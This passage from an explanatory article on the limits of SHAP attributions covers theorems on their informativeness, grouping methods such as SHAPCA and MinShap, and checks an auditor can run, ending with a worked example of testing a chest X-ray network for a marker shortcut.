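Interventional SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when inputs are correlated, because it can credit an input that the model ignores.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some background examples lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. The set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with many different behaviours outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

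The problem can occur even in a model with one input. Suppose the background values are 0 and 3, with equal frequency, and the example's value is 1. Model A's score rises linearly from 0 at an input of 0 to 1.5 at an input of 1.5, then falls back to 0 at an input of 3. Model B's score also starts and ends at 0, but it peaks at 1.25 when the input is 0.5. Both models give the example a score of 1 and have an average background score of 0, so the SHAP value is 1 in both. But increasing the input slightly from 1 would raise model A's score and lower model B's.

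"Random guessing" in the theorem means deciding whether the score rises or falls without using the attribution. Someone who answers "rises" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ for rising models and $1-p$ for falling ones, so the two probabilities add up to 1. For a rule that uses the attribution, the theorem takes the probability of being right about the worst model of each kind. No such rule can guarantee a sum greater than 1, because some rising and falling models have identical attributions.

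This is a worst case over all models in the set, so it doesn't mean that attributions of trained networks are usually no better than random guessing. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in calculations with random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They criticise a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that a value of zero does not justify this conclusion.

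SHAP values still show the effect of changing an input if the model is linear. For any model, an exact non-zero interventional SHAP value still means that the model uses the input somewhere, even if not near this example. The gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change many times and running the model on the results.

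*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attribution to groups. This result supports using regions as players but does not show how to choose the regions.

### How much one explanation can reveal

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the model's prediction. They start with all the models that would make this prediction and keep those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

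By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Intuitively, only a deep tree has enough leaves to produce the required SHAP values and still behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere. The researchers suggest that developers could supply more information, such as evidence that the model is simple or that an explanation also holds for nearby examples. They argue that without this information, such explanations tell auditors nothing tangible about complex models. They also doubt that current methods would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

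A non-zero SHAP value rules out every model that ignores the input, which could matter a great deal if the input is a patient's race. Under this strict definition, the explanation is still uninformative if the remaining models can fit random labels as well as the full set could. The result concerns one explanation for one example, so it does not apply to an auditor who can run the model thousands of times.

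### Checks on a suspicious region

Other experiments can narrow down why a map highlights a region that seems to contain only noise. None of them can identify every cause.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute group values | Many small values that mostly cancel | Why the region moves the score |
| Repeat SHAP with new samples and backgrounds | Errors in the estimate | Anything the model has really learned |
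| Retrain with new seeds | Reliance that depends on training accidents | Artefacts and chance differences in the data |
| Train on the region alone | Information about the label | Suppressors, and whether the original model uses the region |
| Remove the region and retrain | Information that other inputs cannot replace | Information that other inputs duplicate |
| Shuffle the labels and retrain | Credit no greater than accidental fitting would produce | Artefacts |
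| Hold out whole sessions or instruments | Artefacts that differ between them | Artefacts common to all of them |
| Equalise the noise between classes | Reliance on the property made equal | Whether that property is an artefact |
| Compute loss-based importance on held-out data | Inputs fitted by accident | Artefacts also present in the held-out data |

Group values and repeated SHAP runs need no retraining, so they are a reasonable place to start. If a region's credit changes a lot when only the random samples change, the estimate needs more samples. If the credit changes with the choice of background data, the analyst has to decide which background suits the question.

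Grouping can also make maps more stable. Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPCA*, used sparse principal component analysis to replace the wavelengths of a spectrum with ten weighted combinations, each involving a limited number of wavelengths. They trained a classifier on these ten values, computed their SHAP values and spread the credit back over the original wavelengths. To test stability, they trained five models on overlapping parts of the data and measured the cosine similarity of the maps. These are the results for random forests:

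| Data | Map similarity, ordinary SHAP | Map similarity, SHAPCA | Accuracy without grouping | Accuracy with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman spectra of cheek tissue | 0.72–0.76 | 0.82–0.84 | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Reflectance spectra of six materials, mostly animal tissues | 0.33–0.73 | 0.97–0.99 | 94.5% | 93.6% |

Accuracy fell only slightly for forests, but a support vector classifier dropped from 75.7% to 68.1% on the Raman data. SHAPCA explains a new model trained on the combinations, so it can't be used to audit an existing one. A stable map can also be wrong about chemistry, because an artefact present in all the data will appear in every map.

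### What retraining can show

Training a model on a region alone and retraining it without that region can give opposite results. In the earlier example with ten peak inputs and a baseline, the baseline looks useless when a model is trained on it alone, but retraining without it makes the full model far less accurate. This combination is typical of a suppressor. If a region predicts the label by itself but removing it doesn't reduce accuracy, that suggests the region duplicates information found elsewhere.

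Removing one input at a time is less reliable when inputs are correlated. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) proposes using the smallest-contribution score mentioned earlier, with a payoff based on prediction error. In its example, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the label is $X_3$ plus noise. The average contributions are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only $X_3$ remains, which is correct because $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is known.

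In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 examples, MinShap selected similar sets of inputs from one dataset to the next. On average, the inputs shared by two selections made up 0.78 to 0.98 of all the inputs in either, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for the usual method of removing one input and retraining. Repeating the usual method on random halves of the data largely closed this gap but took much longer.

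MinShap's guarantee assumes that the label does not cause any of the inputs. This is often false for measurements, since a tissue's condition affects its spectrum. In the baseline example, MinShap would assign zero to the baseline because it adds nothing by itself, even though the model needs it. For a suspected suppressor, removing the whole region and retraining is therefore safer.

### Shuffled labels and held-out sessions

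Shuffling the labels and retraining shows how much credit a region gets when there is nothing to learn. If the real result is larger than the results of all 99 shuffles, its p-value is 0.01. The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data. For instance, all 20 spectra of an olive oil must get the same shuffled label, or the test will treat repeated measurements as independent oils.

Region totals are a poor choice for this test when data are scarce. In the earlier comparison with 50 examples per class, the totals for faint and irrelevant inputs differed by about 3 points. The total for irrelevant inputs varies by about as much between shuffles, so the test would usually miss the difference. Held-out accuracy or a loss-based importance score is a better quantity to compare.

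Shuffling the labels does not expose artefacts, because it also breaks the link between the label and the artefact. Holding out whole sessions can expose them. If a detector's dark signal happened to be higher when one grade of oil was measured, a model that relies on this signal should fail on a session in which the grades were measured in a different order. The unit to hold out depends on the suspected cause. Zhang and colleagues kept all the Raman spectra of a patient together, which prevents a model from succeeding by recognising individual patients. This split would not detect an instrument fault that affected all the patients in one class.

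If every session contains only one class, splitting or shuffling the data cannot separate the class from the session, and the only remedy is to take new measurements.

Equalising noise requires similar care. In the earlier example of two classes that differ only in spread, rescaling both to the same spread reduces the best possible accuracy to 50%. This shows that the classifier relied on the spread, which might have had a chemical cause. Subtracting a dark reading taken just before each measurement is more informative, because it corrects using only the instrument's state, so it cannot remove a chemical difference between the samples.

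### A decision for an auditor

Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and 60% of the total absolute SHAP value lies outside the lungs. An auditor wants to know whether the network uses a shortcut, such as a marker that technicians place on the images of very ill patients.

If the SHAP estimates are accurate and the method is interventional, the auditor may conclude that changing the area outside the lungs can change the score. The map does not show that such a change would alter this patient's diagnosis, that the network needs this area to classify accurately, or that the area contains a shortcut. The 60% may consist mostly of small values that cancel out. As in the watermark study, the area may also receive credit simply because it stands out.

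The auditor should next compute group values for the lungs and the rest of the image, and then test the network directly. One test is to replace everything outside the lungs with the same area from another patient's X-ray. Doing this with patients who have the same diagnosis provides a control, because the composites have the same unnatural edges but keep any clue to the diagnosis. Here are two possible sets of results:

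| Images | Accuracy, network A | Accuracy, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Outside area from a patient with the same diagnosis | 89% | 88% |
| Outside area from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 88% | 70% |

For network A, the auditor has no good evidence of a shortcut, despite the map. For network B, the additional loss of 18 percentage points shows that diagnostic information outside the lungs affects many decisions. A large drop in the control condition could instead mean that the network is reacting to the edges, or using the outside area to correct for something like exposure, which differs between the two X-rays.

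Network B may still be using medically relevant information from outside the lungs, such as fluid around them or the size of the heart. To find out, the auditor can cover only the markers and test the network on X-rays from hospitals that use different markers. If covering the markers causes most of the 18-point loss and accuracy also falls at the other hospitals, the auditor has grounds to report a shortcut and ask the hospital to retrain the network. If neither happens, the auditor should ask a radiologist what else in that area could indicate pneumonia before calling the area noise.
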